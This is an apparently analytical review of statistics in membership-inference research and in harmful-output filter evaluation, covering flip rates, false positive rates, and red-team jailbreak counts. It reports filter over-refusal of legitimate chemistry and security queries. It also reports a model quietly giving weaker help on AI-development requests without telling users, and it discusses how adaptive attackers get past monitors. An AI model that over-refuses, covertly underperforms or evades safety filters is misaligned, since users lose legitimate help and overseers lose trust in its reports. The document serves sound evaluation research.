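These figures don't describe an attacker with one target, because a record counted as flagged in a run if the attack identified it on at least one of the 128 models that had trained on it. LiRA's TPR at a nominal FPR of 0.001% was about 0.25%, or 62 members per model. Over 256 models, that is nearly 16,000 flags for about 1,550 different records. On average, the attack therefore flagged each of these records on roughly ten of the 128 models trained on it.

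This rule makes some records look stable and others unstable for reasons that have little to do with the seed. If the attack flags a record on 5% of the models that trained on it, the record has a 98% chance of appearing in all 12 runs. It would then belong to the stable core, even though an attacker with one model would miss it 19 times out of 20. A record flagged on 0.85% of its models has a two-in-three chance of appearing in any given run. Much of the unstable fringe may therefore consist of records that were hardly exposed.

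The rule also explains why the number of records flagged at least once kept growing. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues expect that enough runs would flag a large fraction of the training set, but random guessing would do the same. An attack that flags 0.1% of members at random has a 12% chance of flagging a given record at least once in a run of 128 models. That is about 6,000 of the 50,000 images per run, nearly as many as LiRA flags. After 12 runs it would have flagged 79% of the images, compared with LiRA's 36%. LiRA's runs overlap much more than random guesses would, with a Jaccard similarity of 52% between two runs, compared with about 6% for guessing.

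Stricter rules for counting a record as identified didn't make the runs agree much more. In one analysis at a false positive rate of 0.001%, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues kept only records that the attack had never flagged on the 128 models trained without them, and the number of records found in all 12 runs fell from 367 to 90. Requiring the attack to identify a record on at least two to five models raised the overall similarity between runs from 1.9% to about 3.2%. When they required 64 models, no record passed in every run.

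Whether a record passes a filter that allows no false positives depends partly on luck. A record with its own FPR of 0.1% would pass in all 12 runs only 21% of the time. A shared threshold also concentrates false positives on the most exposed records, so the filter tends to remove the records an auditor most wants to find.

Changing the training configuration reduced the overlap further. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues varied the batch size, dropout, image mixing and architecture, and tried starting from a pretrained model. When they combined runs from four configurations, the similarity across 16 runs was 2.5%, so more than 97% of the records flagged at least once were not flagged in all 16. That doesn't mean 97% of the records flagged in any one run failed to reappear in others.

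### Steadier rankings

Each run also ranks the records by exposure. To measure a record's exposure, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues took the median log-likelihood ratio over the models trained with the record and subtracted the median over the models trained without it. The rank correlation between two runs averaged 0.83, where 1 means an identical order.

The top of the ranking was less stable. Each run had 500 records in its top 1%. Two runs had 330 of these in common on average, and 134 records were in the top 1% in all 12 runs. Of the records that dropped out, about 70% were still in the top 3%, and about 90% were in the top 6%. The order at the very top changed a great deal, and several records that ranked first in one run had much lower scores in most of the others.

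To compare rankings with thresholds, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues chose a ranking cutoff that gave a stable core of about the same size. The top 2.24% of records had 368 in common across all 12 runs, compared with 367 for the threshold at an FPR of 0.001%. But only 2,280 records were in the top 2.24% at least once, while 4,833 passed the threshold at least once. The Jaccard similarity was therefore 16.1% for the ranking and 7.6% for the threshold. When the cutoff was chosen to match the core at an FPR of 0.1%, the similarities were 33.9% and 15.2%.

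Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues recommend LiRA for ranking records rather than for picking a small vulnerable set from one run. The recommendation is sound, but the comparison favours the ranking, because a median over 128 models hardly changes if one model behaves unusually, while a single model is enough to add a record to the flagged set. Some of the ranking's stability therefore comes from averaging. The ranking also requires many models trained with and without each record, so it suits a developer deciding which records to protect rather than an attacker with one target, who has only one score per record.

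### Attacks that flag different records

An attack's results can vary even when the target model doesn't change. In *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built several versions of each attack with different seeds. They measured each attack's coverage (the members that at least one version found) and stability (the members that every version found). For example, they trained three versions of Shokri and colleagues' attack on the same shadow data. At an FPR of 10%, each version found many members that the others missed.

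Different attacks also found different members. According to a summary by Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, the Jaccard similarities for six attacks were below 0.4 at an FPR of 0.1%, and only the simple loss attack was consistent. The loss attack has no random steps, so it always gives the same answer on a fixed target. However, it did no better than guessing on CIFAR-10 at low FPRs.

Wang and colleagues argue that an auditor who uses only the attack with the best TPR can miss members that a weaker attack would find. They propose combining attacks, and combining several versions of each. On CIFAR-10, their combined attack had five times the TPR of the best single attack at the same FPR of 0.1%. Using the same FPR is important because pooling the records that several attacks flag would also pool their false positives.

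Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues report that Pollock and colleagues reached a different conclusion. Pollock's group found that, at an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA detected nearly all the records that two competing attacks identified, which would mean that adding those attacks contributes little. The number of shadow models may partly explain the difference, since an attack that uses many of them has less randomness of its own. An auditor can check whether a second attack helps by counting how many members it adds at the same combined FPR.

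### Coin flips in language models

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the target model's seed on attack results for individual records. They trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter language model on the same 524,288 pieces of web text, changing only the seed that set the order of the data. They attacked every copy with LiRA, using the same 128 shadow models, and set each copy's threshold from its own non-members.

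The overall results hardly changed. The AUC was 0.752, with a standard deviation of 0.007. To measure how stable the decisions were for one record, Hayes and colleagues calculated its flip rate, the share of pairs of copies on which the attack gave different answers. If the attack flagged the record on B₁ of B copies and not on the other B₀, this is

flip rate = 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1))

The flip rate is 0 if all copies agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. Hayes and colleagues called a decision a coin flip if a statistical test couldn't distinguish it from a 50% chance, which meant the attack flagged the record on 52 to 75 of the 127 copies.

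At an FPR of 0.1%, about 15% of true positives were coin flips. About 42% had a flip rate of at least 0.4, meaning they were flagged in 35 to 92 of the copies. At an FPR of 2%, 18% of all members were coin flips, compared with 0.03% of non-members. The low figure for non-members is unsurprising, because a threshold that flags only 2% of them on average can't flag many of them half the time.

The order of the data probably explains some of the flips. Hayes and colleagues found that, in a smaller model, text seen late in training tended to be easier to identify than text seen early. A new seed moves each text to a different point in training, so the same text may be easy to identify in one copy of the model and largely forgotten in another.

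A flag on a coin-flip record can be strong evidence that the model under attack trained on it, even though another copy of the model might not give the same answer. Hayes and colleagues conclude instead that a correct flag on such a record is luck and not reliable evidence of membership. But suppose an attack flags a record on half the models that trained on it and on 0.1% of the models that didn't. A flag then multiplies the odds of membership by 500. If 10% of candidates are members, a flagged record has about a 98% chance of being a member. The absence of a flag only halves the odds, so it is weak evidence that the record is not a member.

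The strength of the evidence depends on how often the attack flags the same record when the model hasn't trained on it. That rate can't be measured from Hayes and colleagues' 127 copies, because each record was either in all the training sets or in none. Exposed records can have FPRs well above the pooled rate. If the record's own FPR is 1%, the flag multiplies the odds of membership by only 50, which gives a probability of about 85%.

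The flip rate can also make a fragile flag look stable. If the attack flags a member on 10% of the copies, the flip rate is only about 0.18, because in most pairs of copies the attack flags the member on neither. But when it does flag the member on one copy, it would miss it on nine out of ten others. The share of copies on which the attack flags a record is therefore more useful than the record's flip rate.

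### Explaining an unexpected result

Hayes and colleagues also attacked language models of different sizes, each trained on an amount of text suited to its size. They expected similar results, but the AUC was 0.689 for the model with 302 million parameters, 0.547 for 489 million and 0.654 for 604 million. They suggest that small differences between runs may have changed a few decisions, which can noticeably affect a very low TPR.

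That could explain some of the differences at the lowest FPRs, but not a fall of 0.14 in AUC, which depends on all the records. Even low FPRs involve many records in tests of this size. The 302-million-parameter model trained on about 15 million texts and was tested with an equal number of non-members, so about 150 non-members exceed the threshold at an FPR of 0.001%. If chance explains the result, it must have affected a whole model, as the seed apparently did in Jawad and colleagues' test.

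In a separate experiment, Hayes and colleagues trained models of every size on the same 8.3 million texts and repeated the attack 16 times, each time with a new target and 128 new shadow models. The average TPR rose steadily with model size. It varied more between repeats for larger models and at lower FPRs, so a single run is least informative for the models and FPRs that privacy researchers care about most. Because the earlier experiment didn't use the same amount of text for every size, this one doesn't settle why the earlier results were uneven.

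### How many runs it takes to compare two attacks

The more an attack's TPR varies between target models, the more targets a researcher needs to tell two attacks apart. The worked example here uses results from Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues for online LiRA on the baseline CIFAR-10 models, with either a separate variance for each record or one shared variance. The table gives the average TPR and its standard deviation across the 256 targets, with thresholds set on each target's own labelled scores.

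| Nominal FPR | Separate variances | Shared variance | Difference | Models needed per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 3.96% ± 1.06 | 2.88% ± 1.06 | 1.08 points | 15 |
| 0.1% | 10.27% ± 0.56 | 9.14% ± 0.51 | 1.13 points | 4 |

The last column assumes that the researcher tests each attack on its own independent set of target models and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If σ is the standard deviation and Δ the true difference, the number of models per attack is about

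n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

The difference between the two forms of LiRA is about the same at FPRs of 0.1% and 0.001%, but the spread is twice as large at 0.001%, so the comparison needs about four times as many models there. A t-test needs one or two more models per attack because it accounts for having to estimate the spread. With only one model per attack, the worse form would appear better 24% of the time at 0.001% and 7% at 0.1%.

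Running both attacks on the same targets is more efficient. The researcher subtracts one TPR from the other for each target and tests whether the average difference is zero. If some targets are easy for both attacks, that shared variation cancels out. The variance of the difference is

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2 × ρ × σ_A × σ_B

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations for the two attacks and ρ is the correlation between their TPRs across targets. Even with no correlation, pairing halves the cost, since the comparison at 0.001% needs 15 models in total and not 30. With a correlation of 0.5 the number falls to about 8, and with 0.8 to about 3. A t-test would need about 10 and 6, respectively. The published table doesn't give the correlation, but the researchers could calculate it from their data.

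In the three-seed test, HT-MIA's AUC varied by almost 0.06 between seeds, but its lead over Ratio was 0.016, 0.021 and 0.019. With pairing, the standard deviation of the lead was about one twentieth of what it would have been if the two attacks had varied independently. Pairing will probably help less at very low FPRs, because each attack's threshold there depends on a few extreme non-members, which may be different records for the two attacks.

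Taking the threshold from other models also reduces the spread. At a nominal FPR of 0.001%, it cut the standard deviations for the two forms of LiRA from about 1.06 points to 0.16 and 0.14. One model per attack would then be enough by the formula, although estimating the spread takes at least two.

Those small standard deviations leave something out, however. All the thresholds came from the same run, and Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues found that thresholds varied more across 12 runs than within one. If a researcher carries out R complete runs with T targets in each, the variance of the average TPR is

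variance between runs / R + variance between targets / (R × T)

Testing 256 targets in one run makes the second term tiny but doesn't change the first. A standard error based on 256 independent targets would therefore be too small.

More runs of one training recipe also can't show whether a result holds for another. On the regularised models, the shared variance gave the higher TPR at both FPRs (0.69% compared with 0.25% at an FPR of 0.001%), which reverses the order found on the baseline models.

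### What to report

The number of runs a paper needs depends on its claim. A developer who wants to know how much a released model leaks can attack that model alone, because its seed is already fixed. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues similarly write that unstable flags don't imply that a fixed model is free of risk. A researcher who claims that a defence or training method protects privacy needs several target models, and should also retrain the shadow models at least a few times.

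A paper should state the number of runs and what changed between them. "Three seeds" can mean three new targets attacked with the same shadow models or three repetitions of the whole experiment. The paper should give the TPR for each run, or at least the mean and standard deviation, and say whether an interval describes variation between records or between runs. If it compares two attacks on the same targets, it should also give the difference in TPR for each target. Counting how often each attack had the higher TPR can show a significant difference only with at least six targets, since one attack or the other would be higher on all six by chance about 3% of the time.

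A paper that names vulnerable records should report how many models the attack flagged each record on, out of those trained with the record and, separately, out of those trained without it. The label "vulnerable" alone doesn't distinguish a record flagged on one of 128 models from a record flagged on all 128.

Repeating the full training process takes a lot of computing time. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues needed about 29 hours to train 256 CIFAR-10 models on one graphics card, so 12 runs would take about two weeks. Using each shadow model in turn as the target takes little extra computation and shows how much the results vary between targets. Researchers who can do only one run can use this method and limit their claims about individual records to the models they tested.

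## Harmful-output filters measured on benign traffic

Researchers who study membership inference often have too few negatives, whereas the developer of a popular chatbot has plenty of benign exchanges but no labels for them. The developer can therefore measure how often a filter flags live traffic, but not how often the filter is right.

Filters need very low false positive rates (FPRs) because of the volume of traffic. If users send a billion benign exchanges and a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of them, it interrupts 500,000. At an FPR of 1%, it would interrupt 10 million.

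### Flag rates and false positive rates

A filter's flag rate counts correct flags as well as false alarms. If π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, then

flag rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

where TPR is the true positive rate. The same flag rate can therefore come from very different filters. The table is a worked example that assumes a flag rate of 0.05% and a TPR of 90%.

| Harmful exchanges | Share of flags that are correct | FPR |
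|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 0.050% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.8% | 0.049% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18% | 0.041% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 90% | 0.005% |

The FPR cannot exceed the flag rate divided by 1 − π, which is only slightly higher than the flag rate when harmful exchanges are rare. A flag rate of 0.05% is therefore good evidence that the FPR on the same traffic is no higher than about 0.05%. A fall in the flag rate is much weaker evidence that the filter has improved, because a filter that stopped working would flag nothing.

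A developer can estimate the FPR itself by having people review a random sample of flagged exchanges. If PPV is the share they judge harmful, then

FPR = flag rate × (1 − PPV) / (1 − π)

Suppose a filter flags 0.05% of exchanges, and reviewers judge 160 of 400 flagged exchanges to be harmful. The FPR is then about 0.030%, with a 95% interval from 0.028% to 0.032%. The TPR is much harder to estimate this way. If one in 100,000 unflagged exchanges is harmful, reviewers have to read about 100,000 of them to find one miss.

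Published accounts often treat a flag rate as an FPR. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported that their filter raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of all traffic. Anthropic later described this as a rise in refusals "on harmless queries", and the United Nations University wrote that the filter wrongly flagged roughly one legitimate query in 260. Both descriptions assume, without a measurement, that every additional refusal was a mistake. That is probably close to the truth, since few people ask about chemical weapons.

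System cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and safeguards, also give flag rates. According to Fortune (2026), the system card for Claude Fable 5 estimated that restrictions on help with AI development would affect about 0.03% of traffic. At launch, the model deliberately gave weaker help in these cases without telling users. Users could not report false alarms they did not know about, so complaints could not have been used to estimate the FPR.

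### Messages, conversations and users

The rate also depends on what the evaluator counts. The next table assumes an FPR of 0.05% per exchange and independent false alarms.

| Unit | Exchanges | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One exchange | 1 | 0.05% |
| A conversation | 20 | 1.0% |
| A long coding session | 200 | 9.5% |
| A year of regular use | 1,000 | 39% |

False alarms are not independent, because someone whose work resembles a forbidden subject will trigger the filter repeatedly. If each user has 1,000 exchanges a year, an FPR of 0.05% could mean 50 false alarms a year for 1% of users and none for everyone else.

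Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues counted queries in their 2026 study. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Without the starting rate, that could mean a fall from ten interventions per 100 sessions to four, or from one to 0.4. The 60% figure also covers both correct interventions and false alarms.

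### The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers

In Anthropic's first tests of a prototype filter, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to try to defeat it, and about 183 took an active part. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, none found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that reliably gets detailed harmful answers to most questions in a field. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. Since nearly all of that traffic is benign, the prototype's false positive rate must also have been around 44%.

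Sharma and colleagues then built a filter for chemical weapons that people could actually use. They searched for the thresholds with the highest TPR that kept false positives within three limits:

- On WildChat conversations with several turns, the refusal rate could rise by at most 0.5 points.
- On single WildChat questions, the FPR could be at most 5%.
- On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, the FPR could rise by at most 5 points.

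On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the filter increased refusals by 0.38 points, or a net 19 conversations. Anthropic says the increase was not statistically significant. An evaluator can get that result by comparing the two refusal rates as though they came from separate samples. For example, if the unguarded model refused 1% of conversations, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.22 points, and 0.38 would fall short of significance. But a filter can only add refusals. If both systems handled the same replies, the filter caused all 19, and the exact 95% interval for the increase runs from 0.23 to 0.59 points, which excludes zero.

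With the filter, the model blocked 95% of 5,681 held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without it. The 95% includes attempts that the model would have refused anyway, but the filter also blocked about 95% of those that would otherwise have succeeded, reducing the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

The 5,681 attempts are less informative than their number suggests because they all target the same ten questions. If results for the same question have a correlation of just 0.05, the attempts are equivalent to about 190 independent ones, and the standard error of the detection rate rises from 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points. The larger standard error still reflects only variation among similar attempts at similar questions.

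A filter can also flag a reply only after the user has seen something harmful. In a test on 10,000 complete replies, the filter blocked 96.7%. Sharma and colleagues cut each reply at the point where the output classifier would have stopped it, and found harmful content in 117 of the shortened replies. Counting those as misses lowers the detection rate to about 95.5%.

The false positive rate varied much more between subjects. Exam questions are all benign, so any that the filter flags are false positives. It flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad collection of school and university exam questions, and 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On 1,000 ordinary WildChat conversations about chemistry, the model itself refused 3.6%, and the filter blocked another 3.4%.

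These rates are compatible with an average of 0.38% because few people ask advanced chemistry questions. If the filter flags 26% of such questions, they can make up at most about 1.5% of traffic without pushing the average above 0.38%. A student who asks five of them has a 78% chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms are independent. The developer can use the overall rate to estimate how many users will be annoyed, but a chemist deciding whether to use the model needs the rate for chemistry.

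### The 2026 version

In the later study, Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems on production traffic and against red-teamers, people who try to defeat a system to find its weaknesses. The costs in the table are relative to the rebuilt 2025 design. A high-risk finding is an approach that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost | Share of production traffic flagged | High-risk findings | Red-team queries |
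|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Cunningham and colleagues measured the final system's flag rate of 0.05% in a shadow deployment from December 2025 to January 2026, in which the filter scored live traffic but did not act on its flags. The rebuilt 2025 design flagged 0.073%, so the new design accounts for a reduction of about a third. The paper contrasts the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which is almost eight times as high. The rest of that difference could come from retrained classifiers, different thresholds, a different set of forbidden subjects or a change in what people ask. The saving in computation is much larger than the reduction in flags, and the final system flags slightly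 more traffic than the two systems before it.

The table also shows that a threshold set on public chats doesn't carry over exactly to private ones. Cunningham and colleagues set both the rebuilt 2025 design and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, the rebuilt design flagged 0.073% and the exchange classifier 0.038%, so comparing their detection rates "at 0.1%" means comparing them at two different flag rates on real traffic. The difference doesn't undermine the exchange classifier here, because it flagged less traffic and had fewer findings per query. A developer who uses a probe also has to recheck its threshold after every update of the model it reads.

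The 2025 sample of 5,000 conversations would have been far too small to measure any of these rates. At a flag rate of 0.05%, the expected number of flags is 2.5, and there is an 8% chance of seeing none. Three flags would give an exact interval from 0.012% to 0.175%, which includes all four rates in the table. Measuring a rate of 0.05% to within a tenth of its value takes about 768,000 independent conversations.

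### Thirteen findings against two

Cunningham and colleagues report that red-teamers found high-risk vulnerabilities less than half as often, per query, in the exchange classifier as in the 2025 design. The counts are too small to establish this. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, each of the 15 findings would have had a 24.5% chance of falling on the exchange classifier, because it received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries. The chance of two or fewer is then

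0.755^15 + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755^14 + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755^13 ≈ 0.25

A difference at least this large in the exchange classifier's favour would thus occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes independent queries. A red-teamer sends many variations on one idea, so the 226,000 queries amount to far fewer independent tests. The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, though Cunningham and colleagues consider this unimportant because robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

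Comparing the 2025 design with the final system, which had one finding in 198,000 queries, gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.15. Comparing it with all three newer systems together, which had eight findings in 993,000 queries, gives one of about 0.045. This is some evidence that the newer designs are harder to defeat, but the grouping was chosen after the results were known, and the queries still aren't independent.

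Showing that one system has half the vulnerability rate of another would take much more effort. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided 5% test, the red-teamers would need about 53 findings in total. At the rates seen here, that means about 3.8 million queries, split equally between the two systems.

### Similar F1 scores and different detection rates

Filter developers often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and TPR:

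F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)

F1 is measured at each filter's default operating point, so two filters can have the same F1 at different FPRs. F1 also depends on the share of harmful cases in the test. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compares a new filter with seven other openly available models on 1,479 harmful and 1,716 safe requests. The table gives results for four of the eight models.

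| Model | F1 | Safe requests flagged by default | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8% | 11.6% | 78.6% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 8.6% | 46.6% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.1% | 7.7% | 66.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 76.5% | 4.8% | 66.1% | 74.9% |

Iris and DeepSeek have nearly the same F1, but at a 5% FPR Iris catches 32 percentage points more of the harmful requests. GPT-OSS-Safeguard scores 12 points lower than DeepSeek on F1 but catches far more harmful requests at that FPR. At a 10% FPR, DeepSeek catches more than GPT-OSS-Safeguard and nearly as many as Iris.

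DeepSeek's sharp drop comes from how it is scored. It is a general-purpose language model that reasons about a request and then writes a verdict. Ovalle and colleagues derived a score from the probability it gave to a "violating" verdict, and for models of this kind that probability is usually close to 0 or 1. DeepSeek's default verdicts flag 8.6% of safe requests, so meeting a 5% false positive limit means removing some flags, and the scores don't reliably show which ones to remove.

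Discarding DeepSeek's flags at random would have worked slightly better than thresholding its score. The model's F1 and FPR imply that its default verdicts catch about 87% of harmful requests. Keeping a random 57% of its flags would bring the FPR to 5% and the TPR to about 50%, compared with 46.6% for the score threshold. With a lower reasoning setting, the same model caught 55.1%. The result at 5% FPR therefore reflects a poor score more than poor verdicts, but a developer who needs a low FPR has to use the score.

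Ovalle and colleagues chose each threshold on the same requests they used to measure detection. When they checked the results by cross-validation, no model's TPR at the 5% FPR limit changed by more than 1.2 points. Iris leads at that limit by too much for sampling error to explain, although its developers also designed the benchmark. Many of the safe requests are deliberately borderline, so a filter with a 5% FPR on this test could have a much lower FPR on ordinary traffic. Ovalle and colleagues advise users to choose a threshold on a labelled sample of their own conversations.

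The test can't show which filter is best at an FPR of 0.1%. With 1,716 safe requests, that limit allows only one false positive. The ranking could also change again between 5% and 0.1%, as it did between 10% and 5%.

Some filters can't be set to a chosen FPR for comparison. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 filters by F1, TPR and FPR at their default verdicts, partly because several commercial services return no score. An evaluator can still compare such a service fairly with an adjustable filter by setting the filter to the service's FPR and comparing their TPRs.

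### Small benign sets and wrong labels

Many filter evaluations use only a few hundred benign prompts. In *COGNIT-Guard*, Chen (2026) tested a filter on Chinese legal and compliance questions that mention sensitive subjects for legitimate reasons. The filter flagged one of 238 benign prompts, which Chen reports as an FPR of 0.42%. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.01% to 2.3%, so the true rate could be well below 0.1% or above 2%.

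Chen also reports an FPR of 0.00% in a live test with 130 queries. Accuracy was 99.23%, which means one error, and since there were no false positives, that error must have been a missed violation. At most 129 of the queries were therefore benign, and finding no false positives among them shows at best that the FPR is below about 2.3%, so the test is too small to support two decimal places.

The new filter flagged one of the 238 prompts, while an older classifier flagged 14. The new filter's underlying model flagged 85 before Chen trained it on this kind of question. The improvement over the older classifier is very unlikely to be due to chance, but 238 prompts are too few to show that a filter with one false positive is worse than a filter with none.

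By the rule of three, no false alarms on 250 benign prompts supports only a claim that the FPR is below 1.2%. Claiming an FPR below 0.05% requires about 6,000 independent benign prompts with no false alarms.

Larger sets help only if the labels are accurate. If a share e of the supposedly benign cases is actually harmful, and the filter catches these as often as other harmful cases, then

measured FPR = (1 − e) × true FPR + e × TPR

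If one in 100 outputs labelled benign is actually harmful, a filter with a true FPR of 0.05% and a TPR of 90% has a measured FPR of 0.95%. A filter with the same true FPR but a higher TPR has a higher measured FPR, because it catches more of the mislabelled outputs.

Few labelling methods are accurate enough to avoid this. Ovalle and colleagues labelled their training data with a panel of language models, which agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of replies. Chen's two annotators agreed more closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, and a third person settled their disagreements. Even so, one mislabelled prompt could account for all of the measured 0.42%.

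Evaluators can recheck every benign case that the filter flags, since there are so few. They should mix these with harmful and unflagged cases and hide the filter's decisions, so that reviewers aren't tempted to excuse its mistakes.

### Separate rates for different kinds of traffic

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports separate FPRs for several kinds of benign prompt. The researchers trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, as part of Google's work on filters for its Gemini models. They trained most of the probes on short prompts but also tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares three of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to act as a filter.

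| Filter | FPR, ordinary short prompts | FPR, benign security questions | FPR, ordinary long prompts | TPR, harmful long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 1.05% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens | 1.12% | 6.0% | 82.1% | 100% |
| Probe that uses the highest average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 93.9% |

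The first two probes have almost the same FPR on ordinary short prompts but make opposite errors on long ones. Averaging scores over hundreds of thousands of tokens misses a short harmful request. Using only the highest-scoring tokens catches it, but also makes false positives more likely, because a harmless prompt has hundreds of thousands of tokens that could trigger the filter. An evaluator who tested only short prompts would miss both problems.

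Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold using only ordinary short prompts and short attacks. They minimised a weighted sum of errors, rather than fixing the FPR in advance, and counted false positives on ordinary prompts ten times as much as missed attacks. This puts the best threshold roughly where one more percentage point of FPR would add ten points of TPR. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the standard cost formula implies that a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

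They accepted more false alarms on security questions, arguing that occasional mistakes there are tolerable. These false alarms affect security professionals, whose questions the selected probe flags almost ten times as often as ordinary prompts. On benign security conversations with several turns, its FPR was 11.5%. The published rates for that test are all multiples of 1/61, so it probably had 61 conversations, of which the probe flagged seven. If so, the exact confidence interval runs from about 5% to 22%.

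The choice of probe is also uncertain. Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 random seeds and kept the seed that did best on the validation data. In a resampling test, the selected probe beat the simple averaging probe every time, but it beat its closest rival, which an automated search had designed, only 51% of the time. The results are therefore good evidence that the better designs beat the old ones, but not that any one of them is the best.

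Anthropic took the opposite approach with Claude Fable 5. It describes the safeguards in its documentation as "tuned first for robustness", and it promised in its launch post to reduce false positives afterwards. Setting a high TPR first and then lowering the FPR is reasonable when a miss could be disastrous, but it makes publishing the FPR for each subject more important. Anthropic says that, as of September 2026, its FPRs are lowest for biology, frontier AI development and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). It doesn't give the rates, so a biologist still can't tell how often to expect a false alarm.

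### Detection when people adapt

Because people change their requests to get past a filter, the harmful cases in a test aren't a representative sample of future attacks. A TPR of 95% is an average over the attempts in the test set, but someone who wants a harmful answer will look for an attempt like the 5% that got through. Adding more attempts of the same kind makes the average more precise, but doesn't establish a minimum detection rate for attempts chosen to avoid detection.

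If a filter has a 95% chance of blocking each attempt, independent of the others, someone who makes 14 attempts has about an even chance of getting at least one through, and someone who makes 45 has a 90% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from each refusal. After one success, the filter's TPR on that person's later requests may be close to zero.

The choice of harmful test cases matters even without adaptive attacks. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set seven filters to flag 1% of 10,000 benign WildChat prompts and tested them on 647 harmful requests. The filters tended to miss the requests that the guarded model would answer, which are the ones a filter most needs to catch. On the wording that the model answered most often, the filters caught refused requests between 1.1 and 6.4 times as often as answered ones. Most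 of the AUCs remained above 0.85. A high TPR on a standard test set may therefore come largely from requests that the model would have refused anyway.

Combining two filters gave little benefit beyond that of a higher FPR. The best pair reduced missed requests in one group of 344 from 153 to 108, but raised the FPR from 1% to 1.8%. At an FPR of 1.8%, the better filter of the pair missed 116 by itself. When Karne held the combined FPR at 1%, flagging a request if either filter in a pair flagged it was never better than using the best single filter.

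Red-teaming tests a filter against people who adapt, and its results are most naturally counted per person. About 183 active participants failed to find a universal jailbreak in the 2025 prototype. If they were a random sample of possible attackers, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 1.6% of such people could find one with similar effort. Real attackers may have more skill, more time or a stronger motive than a bounty. For the two-stage system of 2026, Cunningham and colleagues report that no approach from their bounty program got the system to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. Experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. Kramár and colleagues likewise write that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

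People who adapt their attempts to get past a filter leave a record of flags that a developer can use. If a filter blocks 95% of attempts, someone who keeps trying until one succeeds triggers it 19 times on average. A typical benign user with 1,000 exchanges a year and an FPR of 0.05% has only about a 0.02% chance of five or more false alarms in that year, if false alarms are independent. Reviewing every account with five flags could therefore catch many people whose final attempt gets past the filter, unless they spread their attempts over several accounts. But it would also select the graduate chemist, who reaches five flags after about 19 questions at an FPR of 26%. Before using this rule, the developer needs to measure how many flags the most affected benign users collect.
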